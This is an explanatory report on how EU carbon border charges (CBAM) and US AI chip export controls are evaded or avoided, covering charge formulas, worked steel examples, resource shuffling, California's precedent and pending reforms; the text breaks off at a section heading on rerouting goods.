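# How carbon border charges and AI chip export controls are evaded, and what enforcement can see and stop

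## What do the two measures require, and what counts as evading them?

A border carbon adjustment is a charge on imported goods for the greenhouse gases released in making them. The largest one in force is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which has put a carbon price on certain imports since January 2026. An export control requires firms to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used such controls to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China.

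The EU charges for carbon at its border to stop its climate policy from driving factories abroad, while the US restricts AI chip exports to keep a technological and military lead. But officials on both sides have to establish facts about places where they have no authority, such as the emissions of a steelworks in India or the identity of whoever is using a server in South-East Asia. Traders have found many workarounds, meaning ways to defeat a measure's purpose, whether lawful or not. Telling the lawful ones from the unlawful ones requires a fairly exact understanding of each rule.

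### The carbon charge

Under the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), power stations and heavy industry must hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They get these allowances partly at auction and partly free. A steelmaker in a country without a carbon price has no such cost, which creates a risk of carbon leakage, where emissions move abroad because climate policy raises costs at home. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), companies may move production out of the EU, or buyers in the EU may switch to cheaper imports with higher emissions. CBAM is supposed to remove the incentive for both by making importers pay what a domestic producer would pay.

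The charge applies to aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. Importers of these goods need authorisation from a national authority. For most of the goods, importers below 50 tonnes a year are exempt. The authorised importer is legally required to declare the emissions and pay the charge, even though the foreign producer is the one who knows the emissions.

The importer declares a good's embedded emissions, which are the greenhouse gases released in making the good, including its covered inputs, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of product. An actual value comes from measurements at the plant that made the good, and an accredited verifier has to check it. Without a verified figure, the importer must use a default value, which the Commission has fixed for each product code and country of origin. According to *CBAM certificates and price*, a Luxembourg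 government guide on environnement.public.lu, the Commission adds a mark-up to the default values to encourage importers to supply actual values. The National Law Review gives a second reason, that an individual plant may be dirtier than its national average. The mark-ups rise over time, and the Commission has to reassess the default values by December 2027.

The importer then pays in certificates, each covering one tonne of CO2 equivalent. The certificate price is the weighted average auction price of ETS allowances, calculated quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027 (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*). It was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 and, according to the Irish EPA's *CBAM Certificates*, €75.28 for the second. Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, reported €82.32 for the third.

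If importers simply paid that price on every embedded tonne, they would be worse off than EU steelmakers, who still receive many of their allowances free. So the Commission deducts from the importer's bill roughly what an EU producer of the same good would have got for nothing. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), contains the rules for this deduction, and the regulation's recitals list what goes into it. Put together with the other elements, the charge is

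$$\text{charge} = P \times \left[\, M \times (E - f \times c \times B) - D \,\right]$$

where

- $P$ is the certificate price,
- $M$ is the quantity of goods in tonnes,
- $E$ is the embedded emissions per tonne,
- $B$ is the CBAM benchmark, a figure for emissions per tonne that the Commission derives from the benchmarks it uses to hand out free allowances,
- $f$ is the CBAM factor, the share of free allocation that EU producers still keep in a given year,
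- $c$ is a correction factor that scales free allocation down across all sectors if there aren't enough free allowances to go round,
- $D$ is the reduction for any carbon price already paid abroad, expressed in certificates.

For example, an importer might bring in one tonne of hot-rolled coil (steel sheet in rolls, the standard traded form) from a blast-furnace mill in August 2026, with verified actual emissions of 2.0 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a plausible round figure for such a mill. The benchmark for blast-furnace coil is 1.370, according to EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*, and the CBAM factor for 2026 is 97.5%. This example assumes a correction factor of 1 and no carbon price paid abroad. The deduction is 0.975 × 1.370 = 1.336 tonnes, which leaves 0.664 tonnes to pay for. At €82.32 per tonne, the charge is €54.68. It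 would have been €50.00 if the same coil had arrived in the second quarter.

The benchmark depends on how the mill made the steel. For coil made from scrap melted in an electric furnace, it is 0.072 tonnes. If a tonne of this coil had embedded emissions of 0.3 tonnes, the charge would be €18.92, somewhat less than the charge on the blast-furnace coil.

That changes as the EU withdraws free allowances from its own producers. Under the ETS directive, as the EU amended it in 2023, the CBAM factor falls slowly at first and then fast, reaching zero in 2034. With the certificate price and the benchmarks held at the levels used so far, the charge on the two kinds of coil would develop like this:

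| Year of import | CBAM factor | Blast-furnace coil (2.0 t) | Scrap-based coil (0.3 t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €54.68 | €18.92 |
| 2028 | 90% | €63.14 | €19.36 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €106.56 | €21.64 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €134.75 | €23.13 |
| 2034 | 0% | €164.64 | €24.70 |

The schedule may still be relaxed. Neder (2026) reports in *EU ETS amendments* that both the Commission's July 2026 review of the ETS and a September draft by Peter Liese, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, would increase free allocation to EU producers. That would normally increase the deduction for importers as well.

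An importer who keeps a tonne of blast-furnace coil out of the system altogether saves €54.68 in 2026 and three times as much in 2034, so the reward for doing so rises as the charge is phased in. The saving from understating emissions stays the same, because the deduction depends on the production route and not on the emissions declared. An importer who understates the emissions from that tonne of coil by half a tonne saves half a certificate, or €41.16, in either year, which is three-quarters of the whole bill in 2026.

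The gap between default and actual values can be larger than anything in the table. In December 2025, *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* (Steven, 2025) described a shipload of Indian hot-rolled coil sold to an Italian buyer at about €430 a tonne. On default values, the charge would have been about €270 a tonne, or nearly €13.5 million for the ship, though these figures are approximate because they predate the first official certificate price. A blast-furnace mill with a verified value of 2.0 would owe about a fifth of that charge. For such an exporter, verification is worth some €200 a tonne, close to half the price of the steel, which is a strong reason to measure emissions properly but also to look for a lenient verifier.

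The remaining term, the deduction for carbon prices paid abroad, got its detailed rules only in November 2026. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, notes that the Commission explicitly included Turkey's emissions trading system. This matters because Turkey is the second-largest exporter of CBAM goods to the EU by tonnage, according to Oral (2026) in *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*.

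### Deadlines and the reform

CBAM began on 1 October 2023, but until the end of 2025 importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported from January 2026, but payment starts in 2027. Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, reports that the Commission will start selling certificates on 1 February 2027, and that importers must file their first annual declaration and surrender certificates for all their 2026 imports by 30 September 2027. From 2027, they must also hold, at the end of each quarter, certificates for at least half of the embedded emissions they have imported since the start of that year.

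The EU began to revise the law before the first charge fell due. In a public consultation in summer 2025, most respondents told the European Commission that CBAM could be circumvented. National authorities, customs offices and companies had also complained of weak safeguards against misdeclared emissions and what the Commission calls abusive practices. In October 2025 the EU adopted a simplification that introduced the 50-tonne threshold. On 17 December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger amendment, which would extend the charge to products further down the supply chain and add powers against workarounds. The Commission would be able to identify risky imports and set extra conditions for using actual values for them.

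The Council (which represents the member states) and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on that proposal on 1 December 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), the charge would also apply from 1 January 2028 to 417 downstream product codes, mostly industrial goods that are on average almost 80% steel and aluminium. To qualify, a product must meet three tests: carbon costs make up at least 5% of its total cost, imports make up at least 10% of its EU market, and its production causes at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. The annual value of imports under CBAM would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. The deal also includes better traceability, action against "evidence-based abuse" and, according to Silva (2026) in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, a conditional emergency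 brake for price spikes. Both institutions must still formally adopt the text before it becomes law.

### The chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most AI companies trained on in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations a second, so its TPP is the same.

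Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the same control if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Otherwise a buyer could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. A further tier covers some chips between these levels.

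These numbers result from an earlier workaround. The original rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia promptly and legally made versions of its best chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links but much the same computing speed. BIS responded a year later by dropping the link-speed test, and Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, for the new limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 too.

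An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to get one. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", so refusal was close to certain. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, changed this for some of these chips. BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The agency's examples are Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, and AMD's MI325X. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, stayed under the presumption of denial.

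Exports must meet several conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which rules out another model tailored to China. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The exporter must certify that no American order will be delayed and that no factory capacity needed for American customers will go to Chinese orders. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory headquartered in the US must test a sample from it. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China or six other countries, including Russia and Iran.

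The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the milder policy only to exports from the United States to China and Macau. The presumption of denial still holds if an H200 is sent to China from a third country, or if a company headquartered in China wants the chip for a data centre elsewhere. Whether a chip reaches a Chinese city legally can therefore depend on its route. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese server room was strong evidence of an offence, but investigators now also have to find out whether it came in under a licence.

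The export controls also depend on who receives the goods, not only on a chip's speed. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not send US-controlled goods without a licence, often including goods that would otherwise need none. Huawei has been on it since 2019. BIS has to know about a company before it can list it, so a firm founded last month won't be on the list.

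The other part is the reach of US law over chips made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can cover a good made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or machinery. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some. The rule can therefore apply to a chip that a Chinese firm designed and a Taiwanese factory made, even if the chip has never been in the United States. The controls still apply after the first sale. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another (re-export) or transferring it to a new owner within the same country may require a licence.

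### Where the line runs

Evasion breaks the rule, for instance through a false declaration or an unlicensed export. Avoidance complies with the rule but defeats its purpose, as Nvidia's H800 chip did. The distinction is mostly clear in law, but in practice the two can look exactly alike.

Suppose one company owns both mills in the worked example, the one with a blast furnace and the one that melts scrap. It sends its scrap-based coil to the EU and sells the rest elsewhere. The importer truthfully declares 0.3 tonnes and owes €18.92. The company makes steel as it did before and total emissions are unchanged, but nobody has broken a rule, so this is avoidance. If the company instead sends blast-furnace coil with the scrap mill's paperwork, the importer again declares 0.3 tonnes and is charged €18.92 instead of the correct €54.68. This is evasion, but the declaration is identical. To tell the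 two cases apart, an official would have to trace the coil back to its furnace.

On the chip side, a data-centre company in a country for which BIS requires no licence might order a hundred servers with chips that BIS would not license for China. If it forwards them to Shenzhen, it has re-exported controlled goods without a licence, which is evasion. If it keeps the servers and rents them over the network to a customer in Shenzhen, the chips stay in the country. This kind of renting, known as remote access, was for years the standard example of avoidance, and it is the subject of a further rule of November 2026. The American seller sees the same order in both cases, because the forwarding that makes one unlawful happens after the sale, in a building the seller may never visit.

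The line between avoidance and evasion also moves when the rules change. Selling the H800 chip to China was lawful until October 2023. A steel product under one of the 417 new customs codes can enter the EU without a carbon charge until the end of 2027, but will face the charge after that if the deal becomes law. EU law also has a category between avoidance and evasion, called circumvention, which the CBAM regulation defines as a change in trade patterns with no sufficient economic justification other than escaping the obligations. This can include conduct that involves no false statement, such as altering a product slightly so that it falls under a different customs code. The Commission's main remedy is to add the altered product to the list of covered goods, which closes the gap for the future without making past trade an offence. Much of what people call "CBAM circumvention" is therefore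 avoidance.

### Who enforces, and with what evidence

In the EU, many offices share the work. National authorities authorise importers and impose penalties, customs officers check the goods at the border, and the Commission runs the central registry, sets the default values and reviews declarations. Private verifiers hired by the foreign producer check emissions at the plant. In the US, BIS writes the rules, decides on licences with other departments and investigates violations. Customs and homeland security officers can seize shipments, and the Justice Department prosecutes.

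CBAM is a charge on goods entering the EU, so its officials deal with an importer who is inside the EU, has assets there and has an authorisation to lose. The goods also pass through an EU port. Officials can't see the emissions, but they can reach the importer who owes the charge. If the importer surrenders too few certificates, the authority can collect a penalty of about €100 for each missing one, on top of the certificate itself. The chip rules forbid exports, which puts BIS in a worse position. Once a chip has left, both the chip and the person misusing it may be beyond BIS's reach, and a fine can't bring the computing power back. However, American prosecutors can threaten a much heavier penalty, up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation.

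The rewards for evasion also differ. An importer who evades the carbon charge can save no more than the charge on each tonne of steel, so large savings require large volumes, such as the tens of thousands of tonnes that fill a ship. A chip smuggler's profit has no such limit because it depends on how much Chinese buyers will pay, and a consignment worth millions of dollars fits in a van.

Finally, there is more direct evidence of evasion for chip controls than for CBAM. As of early December 2026, no importer has had to file a declaration under the full CBAM regime, so there can hardly be a proven case of a false one. The evidence on CBAM comes from reports from the transitional period, when a wrong number carried little penalty, and from economic models and experience with other carbon markets and customs duties. For chips, there are indictments and guilty pleas in US federal courts, with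 invoices, messages and shipping records attached. This difference doesn't show that chip controls are evaded more, because court files describe the people who got caught, and the first opportunity to catch anyone in a false annual CBAM declaration comes in autumn 2027.

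## How does resource shuffling cut the carbon bill but not emissions?

Resource shuffling means sending existing low-emission output to the market that charges for carbon and high-emission output elsewhere, with total emissions unchanged. The company with two mills in the previous section did this on purpose, but it can also happen without anyone planning it. If many independent steelmakers compete for EU orders, the charge makes clean steel cheaper to import than dirty steel, so buyers switch to the mills with the lowest emissions and the other mills sell elsewhere.

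Suppose a country makes 4 million tonnes (Mt) of steel a year and sells 1 Mt of it to the EU. Mills that melt scrap make 1 Mt, emitting 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and blast-furnace mills make the other 3 Mt, emitting 2.2 tonnes per tonne. The carbon price is €80 per tonne of CO2, about what EU allowances traded at in early summer 2026, according to EUROMETAL's *CBAM price falls on-quarter, Parliament committee amends bill* (2026). The charge is fully phased in, as it should be by 2034, so free allowances no longer reduce it.

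| | Steel sent to the EU | Its emissions | Emissions of the other 3 Mt | Total | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mix | 0.25 Mt scrap-based, 0.75 Mt blast-furnace | 1.775 Mt | 5.325 Mt | 7.1 Mt | €142 million |
| After shuffling | 1 Mt scrap-based | 0.5 Mt | 6.6 Mt | 7.1 Mt | €40 million |

Shuffling saves €102 million, or 72% of the bill, while every furnace runs as it did before. The policy would still look very successful in EU statistics, because the embedded emissions of steel from this country would also have fallen by 72%.

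Swapping the steel costs money. The scrap mill may be further from a port, and an EU buyer may have to approve a new supplier. Scrap also contains traces of copper and tin, which make the steel hard to use for car bodies and other demanding sheet. But each tonne of blast-furnace steel replaced by scrap-based steel cuts the carbon bill by €136, the charge on 1.7 tonnes of CO2. Exporters will keep swapping as long as it costs less than that.

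The incentive to shuffle is much weaker in 2026 than it will be later. The charges on the two kinds of hot-rolled coil in the previous section differ by about €36 a tonne this year, against about €140 in 2034. Little shuffling in the first years would therefore be weak evidence that it will stay low.

### How much clean steel there is to send

The saving also depends on how large the EU's purchases are beside the country's clean output. If the country sells $X$ million tonnes to the EU, shuffling saves, in millions of euros,

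$$
S(X) = \begin{cases} 102X & \text{for } X \le 1 \\ 136 - 34X & \text{for } 1 \le X \le 4 \end{cases}
$$

The first 1 Mt can all come from a scrap mill and is charged €40 a tonne, compared with €142 for average steel. Each tonne beyond that has to come from a blast furnace and is charged €176, €34 more than the average. The total saving therefore falls to €68 million at 2 Mt and to zero at 4 Mt, when no other market remains to take the blast-furnace steel.

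The 1 Mt threshold also determines whether a clean mill profits from being clean. If the EU buys 2 Mt, half of it comes from blast furnaces, and the EU price must cover their carbon charge of €176 a tonne. A scrap mill sells at the same price but pays only €40, so it keeps the other €136, which is a good reason to build another scrap mill. If the EU buys only 0.5 Mt, the scrap mills have twice as much steel as they can sell there. They undercut each other until an EU order earns them little more than a domestic one, and the carbon charge no longer gives anyone a reason to build more clean mills.

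This assumes that the EU buys a fixed amount from the country whatever the price. That is roughly realistic for steel, because EU quotas limit how much can enter without a high tariff, but less realistic for other goods.

### California's ban and its exceptions

California was the first to face this problem, in its electricity market. Its carbon market, which began in 2013, covers power imported from other states as well as power generated in California. At the time, imports supplied roughly a quarter to a third of the state's electricity but accounted for about half of the power sector's emissions, largely because utilities in southern California owned shares of coal plants in neighbouring states or had long-term contracts with them.

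The company that first delivers power to the Californian grid must hold allowances for the emissions from that power. If it can tie the power to a particular plant, it uses that plant's emissions; otherwise it uses a default of 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about what an efficient gas plant emits. A coal plant emits around 1 tonne per megawatt-hour. So a utility that replaces a coal contract with unspecified power cuts its obligation by more than half, while the coal plant can keep running and sell its power to Arizona.

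The California Air Resources Board, which runs the market, anticipated shuffling and banned any "plan, scheme, or artifice" to do it. It also wanted companies to attest that they had not shuffled. In August 2012 Philip Moeller, a member of the federal commission that regulates interstate electricity, warned that such a vague ban could deter companies from supplying the state at all. The board suspended the attestation. That autumn it issued a list of 13 safe harbours, transactions it would not treat as shuffling, and it later wrote safe harbours into the regulation. They included contracts of up to a year and purchases to replace coal power that a utility had given up to comply with another Californian law.

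Danny Cullenward and David Weiskopf (2013), in *Resource Shuffling and the California Carbon Market*, compared these safe-harbour exemptions with the transactions a utility would use to shuffle. They concluded that the exemptions allowed much of what the ban was supposed to stop, above all the sale or early termination of a coal contract.

Southern California Edison's exit from the Four Corners plant in New Mexico illustrates the possible scale of shuffling. At the end of 2013 the utility sold its 48% share of two coal units, about 740 megawatts, to Arizona Public Service, and both units kept running. Running 80% of the time, that capacity would generate about 5.2 million megawatt-hours a year. If Edison replaced all of it with unspecified power, its reported emissions would have fallen by about 3 Mt a year while the two units emitted as much as before. However, Arizona Public Service shut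 three older coal units on the same site around the time of the purchase, so the whole 3 Mt should not be counted as shuffling. The sale also helped Edison comply with a state law against long-term investment in coal power, which would have applied even without a carbon market.

California's utilities did end coal contracts, and reported emissions from imports did fall, but cheap gas, separate renewable power mandates and the closure of old coal plants across the American West may also have contributed. Nobody can observe what the utilities would have bought without a carbon price, so economists rely on models of the western grid. Before the carbon market opened, *Local Solutions to Global Problems* (James Bushnell, Carla Peterman and Catherine Wolfram, 2008) argued that rules on what a state's utilities may buy can achieve very little if the wider market already has enough clean power to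 satisfy them. *Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers* (Meredith Fowlie, Claire Petersen and Mar Reguant, 2021) later used California as a test case. It examines the same difficulty as the steel example, which is that a charge based on each producer's own emissions also changes which producer serves which market.

California had better information about its imported electricity than the EU is likely to have about foreign steel. American power plants above a modest size report their hourly emissions to the federal government, and a few dozen companies imported most of the power. The regulator still couldn't write a definition that covered shuffling but not ordinary trade.

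### Estimates for steel and aluminium

For the EU, there are only scenarios so far, not observations. Sandbag, a climate think tank in Brussels, has calculated one for China. According to Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, China sold the EU 11.2 Mt of goods covered by CBAM in 2025. With CBAM fully phased in, the charge on these goods would be €1,385 million a year if their emissions matched the average for Chinese production. If China sent the EU its lowest-carbon products instead, the charge would fall by 78% to €303 million, or from about €124 to €27 per tonne of goods.

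China can do this because it sells so little of its output to the EU. It exports 2.5 Mt of covered flat steel there a year, which is 0.8% of its flat steel production, and even with downstream goods the share would barely reach 1.5%. Neder notes that a single new plant, Baowu's in Zhanjiang, could supply nearly all of the flat steel if its output were blended with 50% scrap. The plant is designed to make iron with hydrogen and has a capacity of 1 Mt a year. China is therefore far to the left of the threshold in the example above.

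Not all of the €1,082 million difference is shuffling. If Baowu built the plant because of the carbon charge, and it replaces a blast furnace, emissions fall. If the plant would have been built anyway, sending its steel to Rotterdam instead of Guangzhou doesn't reduce emissions. The low-carbon scenario covers both cases, so it is best read as an upper estimate of what shuffling could save on Chinese goods.

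Sandbag also estimates Chinese exporters' net cost after counting the extra revenue from higher EU steel prices, which it expects once EU producers lose their free allowances. The exporters pay a net €935 million in the average scenario but gain €147 million in the low-carbon one. The extra revenue is €450 million in both, so Sandbag seems to assume the same price rise whether or not China shuffles. That may be reasonable if only China does so. If every exporter sent its cleanest steel, more of the steel sold in the EU would carry only a small carbon charge, and prices might rise by less. European blast-furnace mills would then face higher carbon costs without the full price rise that was supposed to cover them.

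In its December 2025 proposal, the European Commission names the redirection of low-emission goods to the EU as a threat to CBAM. The proposal's summary of the impact assessment compares several remedies but doesn't estimate how many tonnes or euros are at stake.

CBAM currently leaves out the indirect emissions from generating the electricity used to make aluminium and steel. Smelting a tonne of new aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, which causes well over ten tonnes of CO2 if it comes from coal and almost none if it comes from hydropower. Counting these emissions, which Sandbag models as a possible extension, would make the charge reflect far more of aluminium's real emissions, but it would also make it much more profitable to send the hydropower metal to Europe and the coal-power metal elsewhere. As long as the EU counts only what the aluminium plant itself emits,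 the easiest way to get a low figure is to melt scrap.

### Why scrap makes shuffling easy

CBAM counts scrap as having zero embedded emissions. A mill that melts scrap declares only the emissions from its own furnace and from any other covered inputs, not the CO2 released when the metal was first made. This is why the scrap-based coil in the previous section has such low embedded emissions.

The EU's carbon charge can't increase the world's supply of scrap much, because that supply depends mainly on how many old cars and buildings people discard and how much metal factories trim off. If a steel group sends more of its scrap to the mill that serves the EU, its other mills must make up the difference with new iron from ore, so their emissions rise while the emissions declared to the EU fall. Scrap is also easier to move than a furnace, so a country can shuffle inputs as well as finished steel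 and doesn't need a large existing stock of clean mills.

The Commission's proposal covers pre-consumer scrap, which is offcuts and rejects from factories, but not post-consumer scrap, which comes from discarded products. Inside the EU, a steel plant needs allowances for everything it emits, including the emissions from metal that ends up as trimmings. Foreign trimmings are counted as having zero emissions, so an imported product made from them bears a lower carbon price than the same product made in the EU. The proposal would add the emissions of pre-consumer steel and aluminium scrap to those of the product made from it. The scrap itself would still cross the border without a charge.

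A mill might make a tonne of coil from 1.1 tonnes of scrap, half of it pre-consumer offcuts. Its furnace accounts for 0.3 tonnes of CO2. If the offcuts are counted at the 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of the steel they came from, they add 1.1 tonnes, bringing the coil's embedded emissions to 1.4 tonnes. At €80 per tonne of CO2, the charge rises from €24 to €112. The mill could save that €88 by passing off the offcuts as post-consumer scrap, and an offcut looks much the same however the invoice labels it. The proposal warns about this and asks the Commission to prevent it.

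The Commission considered counting post-consumer scrap too, but rejected the idea because it could discourage recycling and would conflict with other EU policies. The worry about recycling is reasonable, because if old steel kept its original emissions, steel from a melted-down bridge would count as nearly as polluting as new steel made from ore. But the decision leaves a large part of the problem in place, since a mill that melts old cars will still be the ideal supplier to the EU.

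Even the narrower rule has opponents. The European steel association EUROFER, which otherwise wants tougher action on shuffling, objects that the Commission did no dedicated impact assessment and that the rule could have unintended effects on scrap markets, according to SteelOrbis' *EU strengthens CBAM with broader product coverage and stricter compliance rules*. In *CBAM turns inward*, Moreschi and Medinilla expect recycled inputs in developing countries to lose some of their carbon advantage and compliance costs there to rise. The recycling argument seems weaker for factory offcuts than for old products, because offcuts are clean metal of known composition and factories would sell them for remelting under almost any carbon rule.

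### Charging every exporter the national average

A more radical remedy is to stop using actual values. If the EU charged all steel from the country in the example at the national average of 1.775 tonnes, the charge would be €142 per tonne of steel whichever mill made it, so shuffling within the country would save nothing. Officials wouldn't have to find out who was shuffling or why, or verify individual plants.

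If the charge were based on the national average, the clean mill would pay €142 a tonne for steel that causes €40 worth of emissions, while the blast-furnace mills would pay €34 a tonne less than their own emissions warrant. Companies would also have much less reason to clean up. Suppose a company replaces 1 Mt of the blast-furnace capacity with a plant that emits 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. National emissions fall from 7.1 to 5.4 Mt, and the average falls from 1.775 to 1.35 tonnes per tonne of steel. If the charge were based on actual emissions, the company would save €136 on each tonne it sold to the EU. With the national average, it saves €34, and so do all its domestic competitors, which have spent nothing.

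That example overstates how much one plant can usually move the average, because the new plant is a quarter of the country's steel industry. In China, a plant of the same size would hardly move it. Only the government would have a strong incentive to cut emissions, since it could lower the charge for all its exporters by cutting them across the industry. Some supporters of border charges would be content with that, but one purpose of CBAM is to reward individual foreign plants for reducing emissions, and a national average would remove most of that reward.

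Under this remedy, a foreign mill would pay for its country's average emissions, while an EU mill pays for its own. Exporting countries would probably challenge that difference at the World Trade Organization, whose rules forbid treating imports less favourably than similar domestic goods. The remedy also works only within a country's borders. Buyers could still switch to countries with a lower average, and goods might reach the EU through supply chains chosen for their lower default values.

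A draft opinion for the European Parliament's industry committee proposes imposing default values for a transition period on high-risk goods and countries, on the grounds that exporters can redirect their low-carbon output. This would be harsher than a plain average because default values include a mark-up. If the mark-up were, say, 30%, the charge in the example would be about €185 a tonne, while even the blast-furnace mills owe only €176 on their real emissions. All the exporters in that country, including those under no suspicion, would pay more than under accurate measurement.

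### The EU's conditions on actual values

The European Commission proposed a milder version, in which importers can keep using actual values unless there are signs of abuse. Officials would monitor customs and CBAM declarations for combinations of product and country where the risk of "abusive practices" is high. They could warn importers and ask national authorities to check more closely. Once the Commission found sufficient evidence of a high risk, it would have three months to adopt detailed rules for that combination. An importer who wanted to use an actual value would then have to supply evidence that the abuse had not taken place. The law firm HSF Kramer reads the proposal as allowing the Commission to require default values instead.

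The data needed to raise a first suspicion of shuffling would be fairly easy to get. If a country's steel averages 1.775 tonnes of CO2 per tonne but all the steel it sends to the EU is declared at 0.5, the gap will stand out in the Commission's registry. But honest exporters can produce the same gap if they have always run scrap mills or have just built cleaner plants.

It is harder to say what counts as abuse. The proposal defines an abusive practice as one that someone pursues to gain a benefit by "unduly avoiding" all or part of the charge, so the definition depends nearly entirely on the word "unduly". A scrap mill with emissions of 0.5 tonnes owes €40 a tonne and pays it in full, so it is hard to see what it has avoided. One of the proposal's recitals, which explain the law's purpose but don't impose duties, describes the target more clearly as countries that redirect low-emission goods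 to the EU without trying to decarbonise the rest of their production. A company with several mills could respond by showing that it was cleaning up the others, but an independent scrap mill has no others to clean up. There may be nobody to accuse if the sorting happens through the market, with each firm taking the best offer.

HSF Kramer also suggests that shuffling could fall under a new form of circumvention in the proposal, the artificial adjustment of supply chains to benefit from lower default values. That reading seems strained, because a clean mill that ships to the EU relies on its verified actual value, not a default value. The proposal's rules on proving where a good was made won't help much either, since in pure shuffling the good does come from the clean mill.

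The Council took a firmer line in its negotiating position of June 2026, which explicitly mentioned "harmful resource shuffling". SteelRadar describes this as selling goods from high-emission processes outside the EU and reserving the cleaner ones for the EU. The Council also supported counting pre-consumer scrap, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises stakes with expanded carbon border system to curb loopholes*. EUROFER welcomed the greater recognition of shuffling but complained, SteelOrbis reports, that the measures are mostly corrective and wouldn't prevent the practice. The criticism is fair on timing, because the Commission would first need import data, then a finding and then new rules, and exporters would save money in the meantime.

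Members of the European Parliament wanted to be tough on resource shuffling and also to protect normal trade. Pascal Canfin, a French member who led the work on a related fund for EU industry, presented the rules as a defence "notably against resource shuffling from China", in a statement that EACCNY reproduced. Yet the text backed by a Parliament committee would have limited the circumvention rules to arrangements that exist solely to avoid CBAM, and exempted legitimate business decisions to cut costs, according to SteelOrbis' *European Parliament committee backs downstream CBAM expansion and Temporary Decarbonization Fund*. That test would allow nearly all shuffling, because choosing the supplier with the lowest total cost is an ordinary business decision.

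The provisional deal of 1 December 2026 kept the general approach. Silva reports that the Council says the deal strengthens the Commission's ability to act against abusive practices and harmful resource shuffling. The institutions had not published the full text when they announced the deal, so it was still unclear how the law separates harmful shuffling from harmless shuffling and what it does about scrap. California's experience suggests that how the law draws this distinction matters more than the announcement, because California's ban looked strict until the regulator had to list what it allowed.

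### The case for leaving it alone

Some would argue that resource shuffling doesn't need fixing. CBAM charges for the emissions of the goods that enter the EU, and after shuffling those goods do have lower emissions. Importers have told the truth and paid what they owe. An EU steelmaker that melts scrap also has a small carbon bill, and nobody accuses it of abuse when the customers it turns down buy from a blast furnace elsewhere. Every carbon price is supposed to move demand towards cleaner producers. When demand moves, existing goods first go to different buyers, and new plants come later, once investors can see that clean steel sells for more.

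Kerstin Maria Rippel, chief executive of the German steel federation, disagrees. She argues that sending existing low-emission steel to the EU and the rest elsewhere does not reduce global emissions (Silva, 2026, *WV Stahl supports the expansion of CBAM and calls for solutions*). The federation's members compete with these imports and would want tighter rules anyway, but the arithmetic supports her claim.

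Resource shuffling can even raise emissions. Suppose the country in the example at first sells the EU only half a million tonnes of steel, all from its scrap mills, and import quotas leave room for more. This steel carries a charge of €40 per tonne, while a European blast furnace that emits 2.0 tonnes per tonne of steel has carbon costs of €160, so EU buyers order another half a million tonnes. European mills make that much less and emit 1.0 Mt less. The scrap mills' former customers at home now buy from blast furnaces, which make half a million tonnes more and emit 1.1 Mt more. Global emissions rise by 0.1 Mt, and could rise further if other European companies use the allowances that the steelmakers no longer need. This is carbon leakage, and it happens even though every declaration is accurate.

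The argument about rewarding clean producers holds only when the EU wants more clean steel than its suppliers already have. Dirty steel then sets the price, and clean mills earn a premium. Turkey is closer to this situation than China because the EU is a major customer for its steel. Turkey also has less to gain from shuffling, since most of its mills already melt scrap and its average is not far from its best. Only 0.8% of China's flat steel output goes to the EU, so the premium there would probably be very small. That would change if more countries charged for carbon at their borders, because blast-furnace mills would have fewer places to sell. A rule that distinguished the two situations would need the exporting country's total output and the size of its sales to the EU, neither of which appears in an importer's declaration.

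## Can goods avoid the carbon charge by changing route or form?

Resource shuffling changes which mill supplies the EU. Traders can also keep the same mill and change the steel's route, its declared customs code, the form in which the metal arrives, or the number of companies that import it. Most of these workarounds have both lawful and unlawful versions.

### Sending goods through another country

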